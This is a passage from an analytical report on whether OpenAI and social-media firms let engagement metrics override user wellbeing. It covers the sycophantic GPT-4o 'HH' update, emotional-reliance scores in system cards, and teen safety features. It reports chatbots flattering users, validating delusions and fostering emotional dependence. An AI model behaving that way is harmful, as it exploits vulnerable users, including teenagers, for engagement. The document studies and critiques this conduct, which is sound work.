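| 0 | 6.00 | 5.00 | Candid |
| 0.12 | 5.76 | 5.36 | Candid |
| 0.24 | 5.52 | 5.72 | Flattering |

The preference reverses once the weight passes 0.2. If two changes each added 0.12, each would look harmless in a separate test, but together they would produce a model that flatters users. The real update was more complicated than this example because it also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was similar, though. It said that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that the combination may have made the model more flattering.

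OpenAI tested the combined model before release, which Meta reportedly failed to do with its Reels launches. But none of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy. The company's published guidelines for its models already discouraged sycophancy, and its researchers were studying emotional reliance, but that work had not become part of the launch process. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

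### Why OpenAI released HH

OpenAI's engineers made many candidate versions of the update, kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety, and gave these to some users in an A/B test. One candidate, known internally as HH, stood out. The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, also tried HH in what the company calls a "vibe check" and thought something was wrong. The two accounts differ on how clear the team's warning was.

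| | OpenAI | Hill and Valentino-DeVries |
|---|---|---|
| Result of the A/B test | Users seemed to like the model | Users preferred its replies and were more likely to return daily |
| Testers' objection | Some thought it felt slightly off, but hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy | It was too eager to validate people and prolong conversations, and the team opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy |
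| Cause | Several changes together weakened the main reward signal | Training gave too much weight to exchanges that users had liked |
| Version restored afterwards | More balanced | Also sycophantic |

The most important disagreement is about what the testers had noticed before managers overruled them. OpenAI reports a vague unease about style, but the three employees who described the Slack channel say the testers had identified the fault. Neither account is ideal, because OpenAI wrote its review while under public criticism and the employees spoke to reporters months later. But the employees' version is more specific, and the testers had no obvious bias against a friendly chatbot, since their own team had spent years making ChatGPT warmer.

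OpenAI went ahead because its evaluations and A/B results were positive, while the objections were subjective. A company can't let every tester's hunch stop a release, and hunches are often wrong. In this case, though, the positive results were consistent with the testers' objections. People would probably have preferred HH if it had been a better assistant, but Cheng and colleagues' experiments suggest they would also have preferred it if it were merely more flattering. The testers' impressions offered at least a rough way to distinguish these explanations, which the A/B test didn't. OpenAI later acknowledged that the testers had noticed a blind spot in its metrics.

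HH is therefore an example of growth outweighing concern for users, but OpenAI didn't overrule a wellbeing metric, because it didn't have a suitable one. Its staff had measured how often people came back but had only an impression of whether the model was good for them. That puts people who rely on the impression at a disadvantage in a launch meeting.

### The return to GG

OpenAI began releasing HH on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Many of ChatGPT's most vocal users hated it. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

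The replacement was GG, the version from late March, which was also sycophantic. Sam Altman conceded on X that recent updates had left ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", and GG was one of those updates. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept GG because reverting to an earlier version would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding.

OpenAI has a lot to lose by blocking a model over its behaviour. It puts a model's personality and abilities into the same update, so it can't reject the personality without also giving up the abilities. Fixing the personality separately would take time, and meanwhile competitors would be releasing models that were better at coding.

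GG also shows that public complaints provide little protection. HH flattered people so crudely that they made fun of it, and OpenAI removed it within days. GG was milder and had been in use for about a month. OpenAI made it the default again in April, although Altman and other leaders had been receiving strange emails since March from people who thought ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had. A somewhat less flattering version of HH might also have stayed in service.

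The New York Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. The investigation doesn't divide these cases by model version, so they can't show how much harm GG did. But they suggest that withdrawing HH removed the version that embarrassed OpenAI and left a wider problem.

### What OpenAI promised

In its review, OpenAI made several commitments:

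- Staff would formally treat behaviour problems, such as deception, hallucination and personality, as reasons to block a launch.
- The company would give more weight to hands-on testing and add sycophancy tests to its launch process.
- Some updates would first go to volunteers in an "alpha" phase.
- OpenAI would improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, including its tests of whether models follow its behaviour guidelines.
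- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The first commitment is the most important. Until then, the safety tests that could block an OpenAI launch had mostly concerned harm by malicious users, and the company had used tests of behaviour such as hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. OpenAI now committed to blocking a launch on the basis of a proxy measurement or a qualitative judgement, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good", which was the situation with HH.

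But OpenAI didn't specify how bad a result would have to be, or who would decide. Without a limit, it is hard for outsiders to say that the company has broken its promise. It could review a poor score, decide the score wasn't bad enough, and release the model without violating the promise as written.

### "Healthy engagement" and Code Orange

OpenAI's August 2025 statement rejected time spent as a measure of success but treated return visits as a sign that ChatGPT was useful, which is also the idea behind "healthy engagement". This reasoning is flawed because the HH update had raised the return rate in April, and OpenAI had to withdraw it three days after completing the release. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI had hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023 to track how often people used the chatbot. Some researchers saw no reason to care about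 this, but by April 2025 the return rate had become an important measure of success.

For users who find a chatbot annoying, like the people who mocked HH, return visits over several months are better evidence than those in a short A/B test, because these users will stop coming back. But return visits don't reveal a problem when someone enjoys the flattery and comes back for it. To assess "healthy" engagement, OpenAI also needs a measure that can identify such people and override the data on return visits.

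GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, was a real attempt to reduce the problem. It was less validating than GPT-4o and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the non-profit Common Sense Media, found it better at detecting mental health problems, although it missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. The MIT lab that had worked with OpenAI on its earlier studies also found a significant improvement. GPT-5 was still weak at responding to people who felt addicted to chatbots, which is close to what an emotional reliance metric is supposed to cover.

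Some users disliked the change and felt they had lost a friend. In mid-October Altman wrote that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and the company began to make ChatGPT warmer again. Users could choose a personality such as "friendly", "quirky" or "candid".

That month Turley declared a "Code Orange". In a message to all employees, he described "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and wrote that the new, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The attached memo contained a target of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

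OpenAI could meet a target for daily users with faster replies or better image generation, so the target isn't evidence of harm. Turley's diagnosis is more worrying, because if staff believe that safety improvements are driving people away, the easiest way to meet the target is to undo some of those improvements. The releases that followed partly show whether OpenAI did this.

### Emotional reliance scores from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2

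After its October 2025 work on sensitive conversations, OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard pre-release safety tests. This fulfils part of what the company promised in its May review, since staff now see a score that they didn't have when they approved HH. The scores below come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) and *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). They show the percentage of replies that comply with OpenAI's policy in deliberately difficult conversations. Instant models answer quickly, and Thinking models reason for longer before answering.

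| Model | Release | Score | Failures per 1,000 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Instant | August 2025 | 0.688 | 312 |
| GPT-5 Instant, updated | October 2025 | 0.986 | 14 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | November 2025 | 0.945 | 55 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | December 2025 | 0.938 | 62 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 2025 | 0.812 | 188 |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | November 2025 | 0.785 | 215 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | December 2025 | 0.955 | 45 |

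The first two scores differ from those OpenAI had published two weeks earlier for the same versions, which were 0.507 and 0.976. The August model's failures fell by more than a third between the two cards, although both cards identify the same dated version. OpenAI had warned that the test was new and might change. The difference doesn't affect the comparisons in the table much, but it shows why a limit such as "no model below 0.9" would mean little unless the company also kept using the same version of the test.

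On this test GPT-5.1 Instant failed almost four times as often as the model it replaced. OpenAI called the drop a "slight regression". Whether that is fair depends partly on how many conversations the test contains, which isn't in the card. With 100 conversations for each model, the scores would mean one or two failures against five or six, and chance could easily explain the gap. With 500, they would mean about 7 against 27 or 28, a gap unlikely to arise by chance.

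During the A/B test, OpenAI also estimated how often GPT-5.1 Instant gave undesirable replies to real users. The model again seemed worse than the October version on emotional reliance, but OpenAI had low statistical confidence in this result because such replies are rare and the test was fairly small. It released the model anyway, promised to investigate further, and kept measuring the problem in live use.

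OpenAI had a reasonable case for releasing GPT-5.1 Instant. It still did much better than the August version, both on the difficult conversations and with real users. The October model's score may also have overstated its performance, because OpenAI had just been working on this kind of failure. The difficult conversations are also unusual because they tend to be very long, with bad replies from older models planted in the earlier turns.

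Under a guardrail test like Spotify's, however, weak evidence counts against the release, and OpenAI's error bars were too wide to pass such a test unless the limit was very loose. After HH, OpenAI had promised to block launches even on imperfect evidence. GPT-5.1 Instant was an early test of that promise. Two imperfect measures both suggested a problem, and OpenAI treated them as a reason to keep monitoring the model rather than block its launch.

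GPT-5.1 Thinking is a harder case because its results on the two measures conflicted. It did slightly worse than GPT-5 Thinking on the difficult conversations but better with real users, and OpenAI had high confidence in the result from real users. That measure is usually the better guide to how much harm a model does in total, but the difficult conversations may be a better guide to how it affects the few people in most trouble. A company should decide beforehand which measure takes priority, so that it can't choose whichever one favours the launch.

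### A baseline that moved

GPT-5.2 Thinking reduced failures by about four-fifths compared with GPT-5.1 Thinking. In the same card, OpenAI wrote that its new models "especially improve" on self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance. That was wrong for the Instant model's emotional reliance score, which fell from 0.945 to 0.938, though a difference that small may well be noise.

The more important omission is the October version of GPT-5, which had scored 0.986. OpenAI compared GPT-5.2 Instant only with GPT-5.1 Instant on this test, although it included the October version in the card's table of jailbreak results. The December card alone gives the impression that results for emotional reliance had barely changed, but a comparison with the November card shows that failures had more than quadrupled in two months.

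Comparing each model with the one before allows a score to fall a little at each release without any single release looking bad. This is normal practice, and there is no sign that OpenAI did it to hide anything. A safer rule would be to compare each candidate with the best model so far.

These results give only limited support to the fear that Code Orange would undo the safety work. The Instant model's reliance score rose by 0.298 between August and October, then fell by 0.048 by December, about a sixth of the gain. Its mental health score dipped with GPT-5.1 but reached 0.995 with GPT-5.2, higher than in October. OpenAI described GPT-5.1 Instant as "more conversational" weeks after Turley had complained that the safer model wasn't connecting, so the pressure may have contributed to the dip in reliance scores. The cards can't establish that, and the timing would be the same if the dip had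 been an accident of training.

They also give one score per model, with no separate results for the personalities users can select. Someone who picks "friendly" because GPT-5 felt cold may be more at risk than the average user, and may be talking to a chatbot that behaves differently from the one OpenAI tested.

### GPT-4o and the planned erotica

OpenAI later retired GPT-4o, the model behind both HH and GG. Companies routinely retire old models, so this isn't good evidence that a wellbeing metric forced the decision. But some users were attached to GPT-4o, so a company interested only in keeping them would have had a reason not to retire it.

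The plan for erotic conversations followed an earlier dispute at OpenAI. In 2020 the company's researchers became concerned about Replika, a companion app built on OpenAI's technology, after new charges for erotic messages distressed some of the app's users. Staff argued over whether to keep supplying Replika. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, thought it was risky, while others thought adults should be free to choose. The two companies stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content. Krueger told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

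In October 2025, OpenAI planned to lift its ban on erotica for adults using ChatGPT. It said it would ask a new council of outside experts how this might affect people's wellbeing. A company that wanted the answer to influence its decision would normally ask before announcing the feature.

Ten months later, OpenAI had apparently not released the feature. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an August 2026 update, describes a filter meant to keep graphic erotic content from users. This is the closest the record comes to showing OpenAI hold back a popular feature it had announced. But the card doesn't connect the filter with emotional reliance, and a company has many other reasons to hesitate over erotica, such as age checks and its reputation with advertisers.

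### What OpenAI reported in 2026

By August 2026, OpenAI had changed what it published. The card's main table for adults, which uses the same kind of fixed test as the scores above, has no row for emotional reliance or mental health. Both appear instead in the newer test with simulated users. That test is probably more realistic, but readers can't use the card to continue the series that began at 0.688.

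Scores on the simulated conversations were as follows.

| Model | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 0.987 | 0.816 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 0.965 | 0.839 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 0.988 | 0.852 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 0.989 | 0.967 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 0.961 | 0.901 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August | 0.965 | 0.911 |

The emotional reliance score got worse with GPT-5.5, recovered in the May update and got worse again with GPT-5.6. GPT-5 had also needed an update two months after its release. The differences in 2026 are small, and OpenAI judged the August score largely comparable with June's. But OpenAI seems to release models and then repair them, using the test to identify what to fix. This can work well if the repairs are quick, though people who use the model in the meantime are exposed to its problems.

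The self-harm score showed a statistically significant fall, and the failure rate tripled from 3.3% to 9.9%. OpenAI released the model because tests with real users had shown no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. It said it would investigate why the two kinds of test disagreed. That is better than ignoring the disagreement, but the fall in the self-harm score still did not block the launch.

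OpenAI made GPT-5.6 Luna the default for people using ChatGPT free or on its cheapest subscription, and gave them unlimited text chats the following week. If free users sent 30% more messages and the rate of bad replies stayed the same, they would receive 30% more bad replies. An assessment of the launch should therefore cover both the model and the change in limits.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, renamed the company's main metric from "not_unsafe" to "safe completion rate" and extended it to the model's actions as well as its replies. The wider definition is another reason to be careful when comparing results across cards. The next cards kept some tests in this area. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for a model called GPT-6.1 Terra, has sections on users under 18 and on simulated conversations about mental health.

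The main findings OpenAI chose for its November *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) do not include emotional reliance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, goes through seven of them, including findings on hacking ability, jailbreaks and whether the model can evade monitoring. These are serious dangers, and the order of a summary proves little, but it suggests that a fall in a reliance score would have to compete for attention with findings many people consider more urgent.

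### The under-18 scores and the nickname explanation

OpenAI has a separate, stricter test of emotional reliance for users under 18 and first published the test's results in the August 2026 card. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.921 and GPT-5.6 Luna 0.927, close to their predecessors' scores. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did better than Sol.

Scores may then have fallen sharply with OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an update published on 7 October. Unconfirmed figures put the new scores at 0.770 for Sol and 0.734 for Luna, which would mean that failures rose from 79 to 230 per 1,000 replies for Sol and from 73 to 266 for Luna. OpenAI reportedly attributes the drop to the test being too sensitive to harmless nicknames.

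The explanation is plausible, since a 15-year-old might ask ChatGPT to say "Captain" while helping with chemistry revision, and an automatic grader could mistake this for an unhealthy attachment. OpenAI has found grader errors before. When GPT-5.2 failed some tests involving self-harm images, staff examined the failures by hand and traced them to the grader. They also blamed the grader for some of GPT-5.2 Instant's jailbreak failures, but acknowledged that others were real.

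Nicknames aren't always harmless. In the OpenAI and MIT studies, pet names counted as one cue of an emotional relationship with ChatGPT. The test ought to catch a chatbot that calls a lonely teenager "my love" every night.

The explanation also doesn't account for the drop in scores. If the test had always penalised nicknames too heavily, it should have marked down the August models too. For the scores to fall this far, either OpenAI changed the test between August and October, or the new models began using nicknames much more often. If the test changed, OpenAI could run the August models through the new version and see whether their scores also fell. If the models changed, the test has detected a real change in behaviour, and OpenAI would need to show that it is harmless.

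To explain the whole fall, harmless nicknames would have to make up about two-thirds of Sol's failures and nearly three-quarters of Luna's. OpenAI could check this by removing the nicknames from both the old and new models' replies and grading them again. If Luna's failures then dropped from 266 to around 75, the explanation would be right. If they dropped only to 240, most of the fall would remain unexplained.

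Human graders should also read a sample of replies without knowing which model wrote them or what score the automatic grader gave. The sample should include replies that passed. If a company checks only the failures, it will find only grading mistakes that made its model look worse, so every correction will raise the score.

It would help to know when staff first noticed the problem, because a note about nicknames from July would be much more convincing than one from launch week. If OpenAI fixes the test by telling the grader to ignore nicknames, the score will probably recover even if the models are no better for teenagers. An honest fix would keep penalising the pet names that matter, and OpenAI would publish the old and new versions of the test together for a few releases.

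Without this evidence, outsiders can't tell a faulty test from a captured one. In both cases, the score falls, the company says the score is misleading, and the model stays in use. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* gives some outside reason for concern. It tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI introduced a teen mode in August 2026, and found that ChatGPT still talked like a friend when teenagers treated it as a person. That testing seems to predate the October models, so it can't settle whether nicknames explain their scores, but the findings make it less safe to assume that the failures were trivial.

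### Whether reliance results stop launches

OpenAI knows how to make a launch depend on meeting safety requirements. For GPT-6 Astra, it required the model to pass alignment tests before staff could use it internally, and it paused work that didn't meet its new security rules. It also adjusted which requests the GPT-6.2 models would refuse after those models became easier to jailbreak. Bad results and broken rules had visible consequences in these cases, but the regressions in emotional reliance and self-harm described above led to promises of further monitoring.

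System cards are incomplete evidence, however, because OpenAI writes them for models it releases. If a reliance score stopped a candidate, OpenAI might not publish a card or announce the decision. It discarded many versions of the April 2025 update before HH reached its A/B test, and it could be discarding versions today because people become too attached to them. The cards therefore show that a lower score doesn't always block a launch, but they can't rule out that it sometimes does. OpenAI has referred to "safety launch requirements" without giving the limits in these cards, so outsiders can't tell how close GPT-5.1 Instant or GPT-5.6 Sol came to failing.

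OpenAI's clearest response to reliance was the October 2025 update to GPT-5, which greatly reduced failures in a model people were already using. Turley's complaint that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users suggests that the improvements had a commercial cost, and most of them lasted through the following months. But OpenAI made the update after the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT before his death, filed a wrongful-death lawsuit in August. As with Meta's private accounts for teenagers, it is hard to know whether the company would have accepted the cost on the basis of its own metric alone.

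## Do break reminders, time limits and teen modes work?

Companies often respond to complaints about overuse by adding a feature, such as a break reminder or a mode for teenagers. The feature can only help people who have it switched on, so it matters whether it is on by default and how many people use it. It also has to change what they do, and even then their lives may not improve. A company could truthfully report that millions of teenagers have a time limit without knowing whether any of them sleep better.

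A feature can fail because of a bug or a bad idea, or because the company knows that a stronger version would reduce use and chooses not to build it. Only the second kind of failure is capture, though a company that never checks whether its features work deserves some blame too. To tell the two apart, outsiders need to know how much a good feature could achieve and what the company wanted from the one it built.

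### The phone-limit experiment

People who set their own time limits can cut their use by a fair amount. For *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram ads and asked them to install an Android app that recorded their screen time. The results cover the 1,933 who completed the study. At the start, these people averaged 153 minutes a day on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

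The researchers gave some participants, chosen at random, a time-limit function. These participants set a daily limit for each app, and any change took effect only the next day. The phone warned them five minutes and one minute before they reached a limit, then closed the app. Some could get more time immediately, some had to wait 2, 5 or 20 minutes, and some could not get more at all.

Over 12 weeks, people with the limit-setting function used the six apps 22 minutes less per day than the control group, a reduction of 16%. Nobody paid them to set limits, but 78% set limits strict enough to affect them and kept using them into the final weeks. On average, they were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the function for another three weeks.

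The effect on wellbeing was much less clear. *Digital addiction*, a later policy brief by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), reports that people with limits described fewer signs of addiction, such as losing sleep because of their phones. Their overall wellbeing rose by 0.04 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. In the same experiment, paying some people to use the apps less cut their use by 56 minutes a day and raised their wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations. The gain per minute of reduced use was about the same in both cases, so the limits may have helped by an amount too small for the experiment to detect. A simple comparison would need about 10,000 people in each group to detect an effect of 0.04 reliably.

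These results are probably close to the most a voluntary tool can achieve. The surveys guided people through setting limits that matched their own ideal screen time, and the researchers expect that simply offering the function would have had less effect. The participants were volunteers with an average age of 34, so the experiment can't show how limits would affect a 14-year-old.

Ordinary limit tools are much weaker. Allcott and colleagues write that most large platforms and devices have them but people rarely use them, partly because they are buried in settings menus. Most built-in tools, including Apple's Screen Time, also let people override a limit immediately. In the experiment, 89% of people given the limit function used it, so the average reduction works out at about 25 minutes for each person who set limits. If only 5% of a platform's users set limits and each saved 25 minutes, average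 use would fall by little more than a minute. Instagram's option to hide like counts also depends on people choosing to use it.

However, a company can offer a weak limit in good faith. People may abandon a tool that never lets them change their minds, and about 42% of the participants already thought they used their phones the right amount. Allcott and colleagues suggest that a short delay may work better than a hard block or an instant override, because the temptation may pass while the user waits.

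### TikTok's 60-minute prompt

TikTok announced in March 2023 that it would give every user under 18 a daily limit of 60 minutes. The limit was on by default, so teenagers didn't have to find it and turn it on. But when the hour was up, they could enter a passcode and carry on watching.

Kentucky's attorney general sued TikTok in October 2024, and a faulty redaction left parts of the complaint readable. *TikTok executives know about app's effect on teens, lawsuit documents allege* (Allyn, Goodman and Kerr, NPR, 2024) describes these passages. In TikTok's tests, the prompt reduced teenagers' average use from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, still well past the supposed limit. This 1.4% fall is less than a tenth of the percentage reduction in the phone-limit experiment, although the two groups were very different.

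According to the complaint, TikTok measured the tool's success by whether it was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage". A project manager wrote, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent." A TikTok spokesman replied that the complaint cherry-picked misleading quotes and took outdated documents out of context. He said the default time limits were among several safety features the company had introduced voluntarily.

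A company that judges a time limit by its press coverage has little reason to make the limit stronger. The manager's remark might look better in context. A company could use a prompt to make teenagers decide deliberately whether to continue, and some would reasonably decide to finish a video. TikTok could have tested that by asking them later whether they were glad they had stayed, which press coverage doesn't show.

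TikTok's prompt is the clearest example here of a company leaving a feature weak. TikTok knew how little the prompt did, and the complaint alleges that it did not revisit the problem. However, the quotations come from one side of a lawsuit, and none of them shows TikTok deciding to reject a stronger version.

### Instagram's teen safety tools

Instagram began moving teenagers into "Teen Accounts" in September 2024. These accounts are private by default, silence notifications overnight and remind teenagers to leave the app after an hour a day. Meta said in April 2025 that 97% of users aged 13 to 15 had kept the default restrictions. But users under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen the settings, so the figure doesn't show that teenagers find the restrictions useful.

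Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director who later testified against the company in Congress, worked with academic researchers and child-safety groups to test Instagram's safety tools. Their report, *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025), covers 47 tools that Meta had announced. They judged that 8 worked as described, 9 reduced harm but had limitations, and 30 were ineffective or no longer available.

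Some of the failures were basic. Testers could get around a block on searches for self-harm content by slightly changing the search term, and an anti-bullying filter missed phrases that Meta had used to promote the filter. The setting that silences notifications at night did work.

Meta said the report misrepresented its efforts and misstated how the tools work. It also said that teenagers with the new protections saw less sensitive content, received less unwanted contact and spent less time on Instagram at night. This could be true even if most of the tools failed Béjar's tests. The count gives a default that affects every teenager the same weight as an obscure setting, and groups discontinued tools with broken ones. The tests show that a determined teenager can evade a filter, but not how many do.

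But Meta's reply did not explain why a bullying filter would miss the company's own examples. The tests are good evidence that many of the tools did not work, but much weaker evidence that Meta wanted them to fail, because blocking a misspelled search for self-harm would barely reduce use of its products. Neglect seems more likely, perhaps because nobody at Meta had to keep testing the tools after the company announced them.

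### ChatGPT's break reminders

ChatGPT began suggesting breaks during long sessions in August 2025, as Neowin's *ChatGPT will now remind users to take breaks in lengthy sessions* reported. The reminders are on by default, and users can ignore them and keep typing.

OpenAI published some evidence on the effect of break reminders in October 2026, in its first report on how teenagers use ChatGPT. In nearly half of the teenagers' conversations where a reminder appeared, the user took a break or ended the chat within five minutes, according to a Reuters story carried by Geo News, *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026).

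This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of these conversations would have stopped anyway. Suppose that, without a reminder, long chats would end at random moments and last another eight minutes on average. About 46% of them would end within five minutes, so a reminder with no effect would seem to work nearly half the time.

OpenAI could measure the reminder's effect by withholding it from a random half of the conversations that qualify for one. If 47% of chats stopped with the reminder and 44% without it, the reminder would have raised the share that stopped by only three percentage points. Detecting that difference would take about 4,400 conversations in each group, a tiny number for ChatGPT. The company should also check whether users came back ten minutes later, and ask some of them about their sleep or their time with friends.

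No company or university appears to have published a controlled test of break reminders in a chatbot. The phone-limit experiment is a poor substitute, because its participants chose their limits in advance and most could not dismiss them immediately. TikTok's prompt is a closer comparison, and it had almost no effect. Chatbot reminders may work better than that, because someone who has finished a homework question may be easier to interrupt than someone watching videos.

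The reminders would also miss much of the problem because they appear only in long sessions. In Milton and colleagues' survey, the young people who called themselves dependent stood out for how often they used chatbots, not for how long.

Reminders don't conflict much with OpenAI's commercial interests either, since a user who stops at midnight and comes back in the morning still counts as a daily user. So outsiders can learn little from the reminders about whether OpenAI would accept slower growth to protect users. The reminders may well be useless, but there is no evidence that OpenAI keeps them weak to protect its usage figures.

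The same report said that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that less than 2% use it for more than three hours straight. The average is reassuring about typical teenagers, but the second group could still be large. If ChatGPT had 50 million teenage users, 2% would be a million.

### Parental controls and trusted contacts

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. A parent who links an account to a teenager's can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, and OpenAI says parents can also turn off voice mode and receive notifications about possible self-harm. These quiet hours are the closest thing in ChatGPT to the phone experiment's limits, because someone chooses them in advance. Allcott and colleagues think parental controls could do for children what self-set limits do for adults.

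The controls do nothing until a parent links the accounts. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) reports "encouraging engagement from families" but gives no number. The number matters because if only one teenager in ten has a linked account, even a perfect alert system can warn only one family in ten. The parents who link accounts may also be the ones who were already paying attention.

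In the February update, OpenAI also announced a "trusted contact" feature that would let adults name someone for it to notify when they may need support. The feature could be valuable for a person who has had crises before and expects another, because they can choose the contact while they are well. It seems less suited to emotional reliance, because someone who has replaced their friends with ChatGPT may have nobody to name, or may not want their contact to know how much they rely on it.

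OpenAI set no target in the update for how many people should use either feature, and did not say how it would judge whether the features helped. A useful target would be the share of people in crisis who reach a friend or a professional, though OpenAI would need follow-up surveys to measure it.

### ChatGPT for Teens

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced a mode for users aged 13 to 17. ChatGPT turns it on automatically when users give an age in that range or OpenAI's software estimates that they are under 18. The mode includes break reminders, stricter rules on sensitive subjects, and a study mode that guides students through a problem instead of solving it for them. Teenagers or their parents can also set "Study Hours", when study mode is on by default.

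The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the non-profit Common Sense Media, had tested ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts in July and early August. After the launch, it ran the same prompts again on the same kinds of accounts, bringing the total to more than 4,000 prompts. It rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for under-18s and urged OpenAI to keep teenagers off it.

Some protections worked. Fried (2026) reports in *Not safe for kids* that ChatGPT generally refused to give instructions for suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, and did not engage in sexual or romantic role-play. The institute and OpenAI mainly disagreed about other features.

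| Feature | Institute's finding | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Parental alerts | None on more than a dozen new linked accounts, despite explicit talk of suicide, self-harm or disordered eating | Much of the testing took place before the accounts had finished linking, which can take hours |
| Crisis referrals | ChatGPT missed more than one in four that testers thought necessary | Larger-scale data show an increase in hotline information displayed to under-18s |
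| Age detection | Accounts registered to adults never switched to teen mode, even when testers said they were 13 | The system needs several signals and up to two weeks, and adds some protections meanwhile |
| Study Hours | Teenagers can leave study mode by deleting a prefix | The flexibility is deliberate |

The institute also found that some protections had worsened since the launch. In *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), the institute's programme director, Robbie Torney, made the milder claim that the new version "isn't actually acting that differently" from the old one. Repeating the same prompts was a sensible way to look for changes, but it can't establish that teen mode caused them. OpenAI also gave free users a new default model in August, which handled self-harm worse than its predecessor in OpenAI's own tests.

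Common Sense Media campaigns on children's use of technology, so it may be inclined to judge ChatGPT harshly. It also receives money from OpenAI and other technology companies, including some whose products it evaluates, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). The institute says it has complete editorial independence. The funding makes hostility to OpenAI a less likely explanation for the results.

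### The missing alerts

The dispute over parental alerts is the most serious, because a parent might watch a child less closely after turning them on. Testers discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour without triggering an alert. They received alerts only on accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive subjects, so the institute suspected that the system responds to a history of such conversations rather than to the severity of what a teenager writes.

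OpenAI's explanation could account for some of the missing alerts. But Common Sense Media told Reuters that some of the accounts had been linked for long enough and produced no timely alert. If there were six such accounts and the alerts worked half the time, the chance of getting none would be under 2%. That calculation assumes the accounts were independent. A single fault could have affected them all, but it would also affect real families. OpenAI could resolve much of the dispute by publishing when each test account finished linking.

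Even if OpenAI is right, a parent who links the accounts because of a frightening conversation may have no protection that night. A fairly simple fix would be for ChatGPT to show parents whether alerts are active yet.

A company can also have legitimate reasons to send few alerts. Suicidal crises are rare, so a sensitive detector would alarm many parents whose children were writing a story or worrying about a friend. An alert could also put a teenager in danger at home. OpenAI has promised alerts only in "limited high-risk situations", and the missing alerts look more like the result of a slow or overcautious system than an attempt to protect usage. Definite events are easier to report to parents. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that since July OpenAI has told parents with linked accounts when it deactivates their teenager's account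 over violence.

### Crisis referrals and age detection

OpenAI's reply on crisis referrals doesn't really answer the criticism. Suppose 1,000 teenagers needed a hotline number in July and ChatGPT gave it to 800 of them, while in September 1,500 needed one and ChatGPT gave it to 1,095. The number of referrals would have risen by 37%, but the share of missed referrals would also have risen, from 20% to 27%. OpenAI has the larger sample, but it should report how often ChatGPT gives the number when a teenager needs it. The institute's figure measures that more directly, although it depends on the testers' judgement of when a referral was necessary.

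The dispute about age is partly about what counts as failure. A user who claims to be 13 may be joking, and if the switch were automatic, one joke could restrict an adult's account. Repeated claims over many days ought to count for more. OpenAI said at the end of October that it had strengthened the system, which now keeps checking for new signals and moves users when it finds them, according to Constantin. This suggests the company was willing to put more teenagers into the restricted version, though outsiders would have to repeat the test to find out whether the change worked.

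The institute's prompts also don't measure whether teenagers are better off. They show how ChatGPT replies to testers, but a teenager might ignore a hotline number or get help without one. OpenAI reported that users with access to teen mode sent more messages about education and used tools such as study mode. This may be good for them, but it is also a kind of engagement, and it doesn't show that they learned more. OpenAI introduced the features gradually, so it could have chosen at random which accounts got them first and compared the two groups' schoolwork, sleep and loneliness.

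### Study Hours

Study Hours is the only disputed feature that OpenAI admits it made easy to bypass. A teenager can get ordinary answers during hours a parent set aside for study mode by deleting the "@study" prefix. A separate option, "Show me the answer", lets students skip the tutoring. OpenAI told Fried that it had consulted education experts and teenagers and preferred a flexible arrangement to a hard parental lock.

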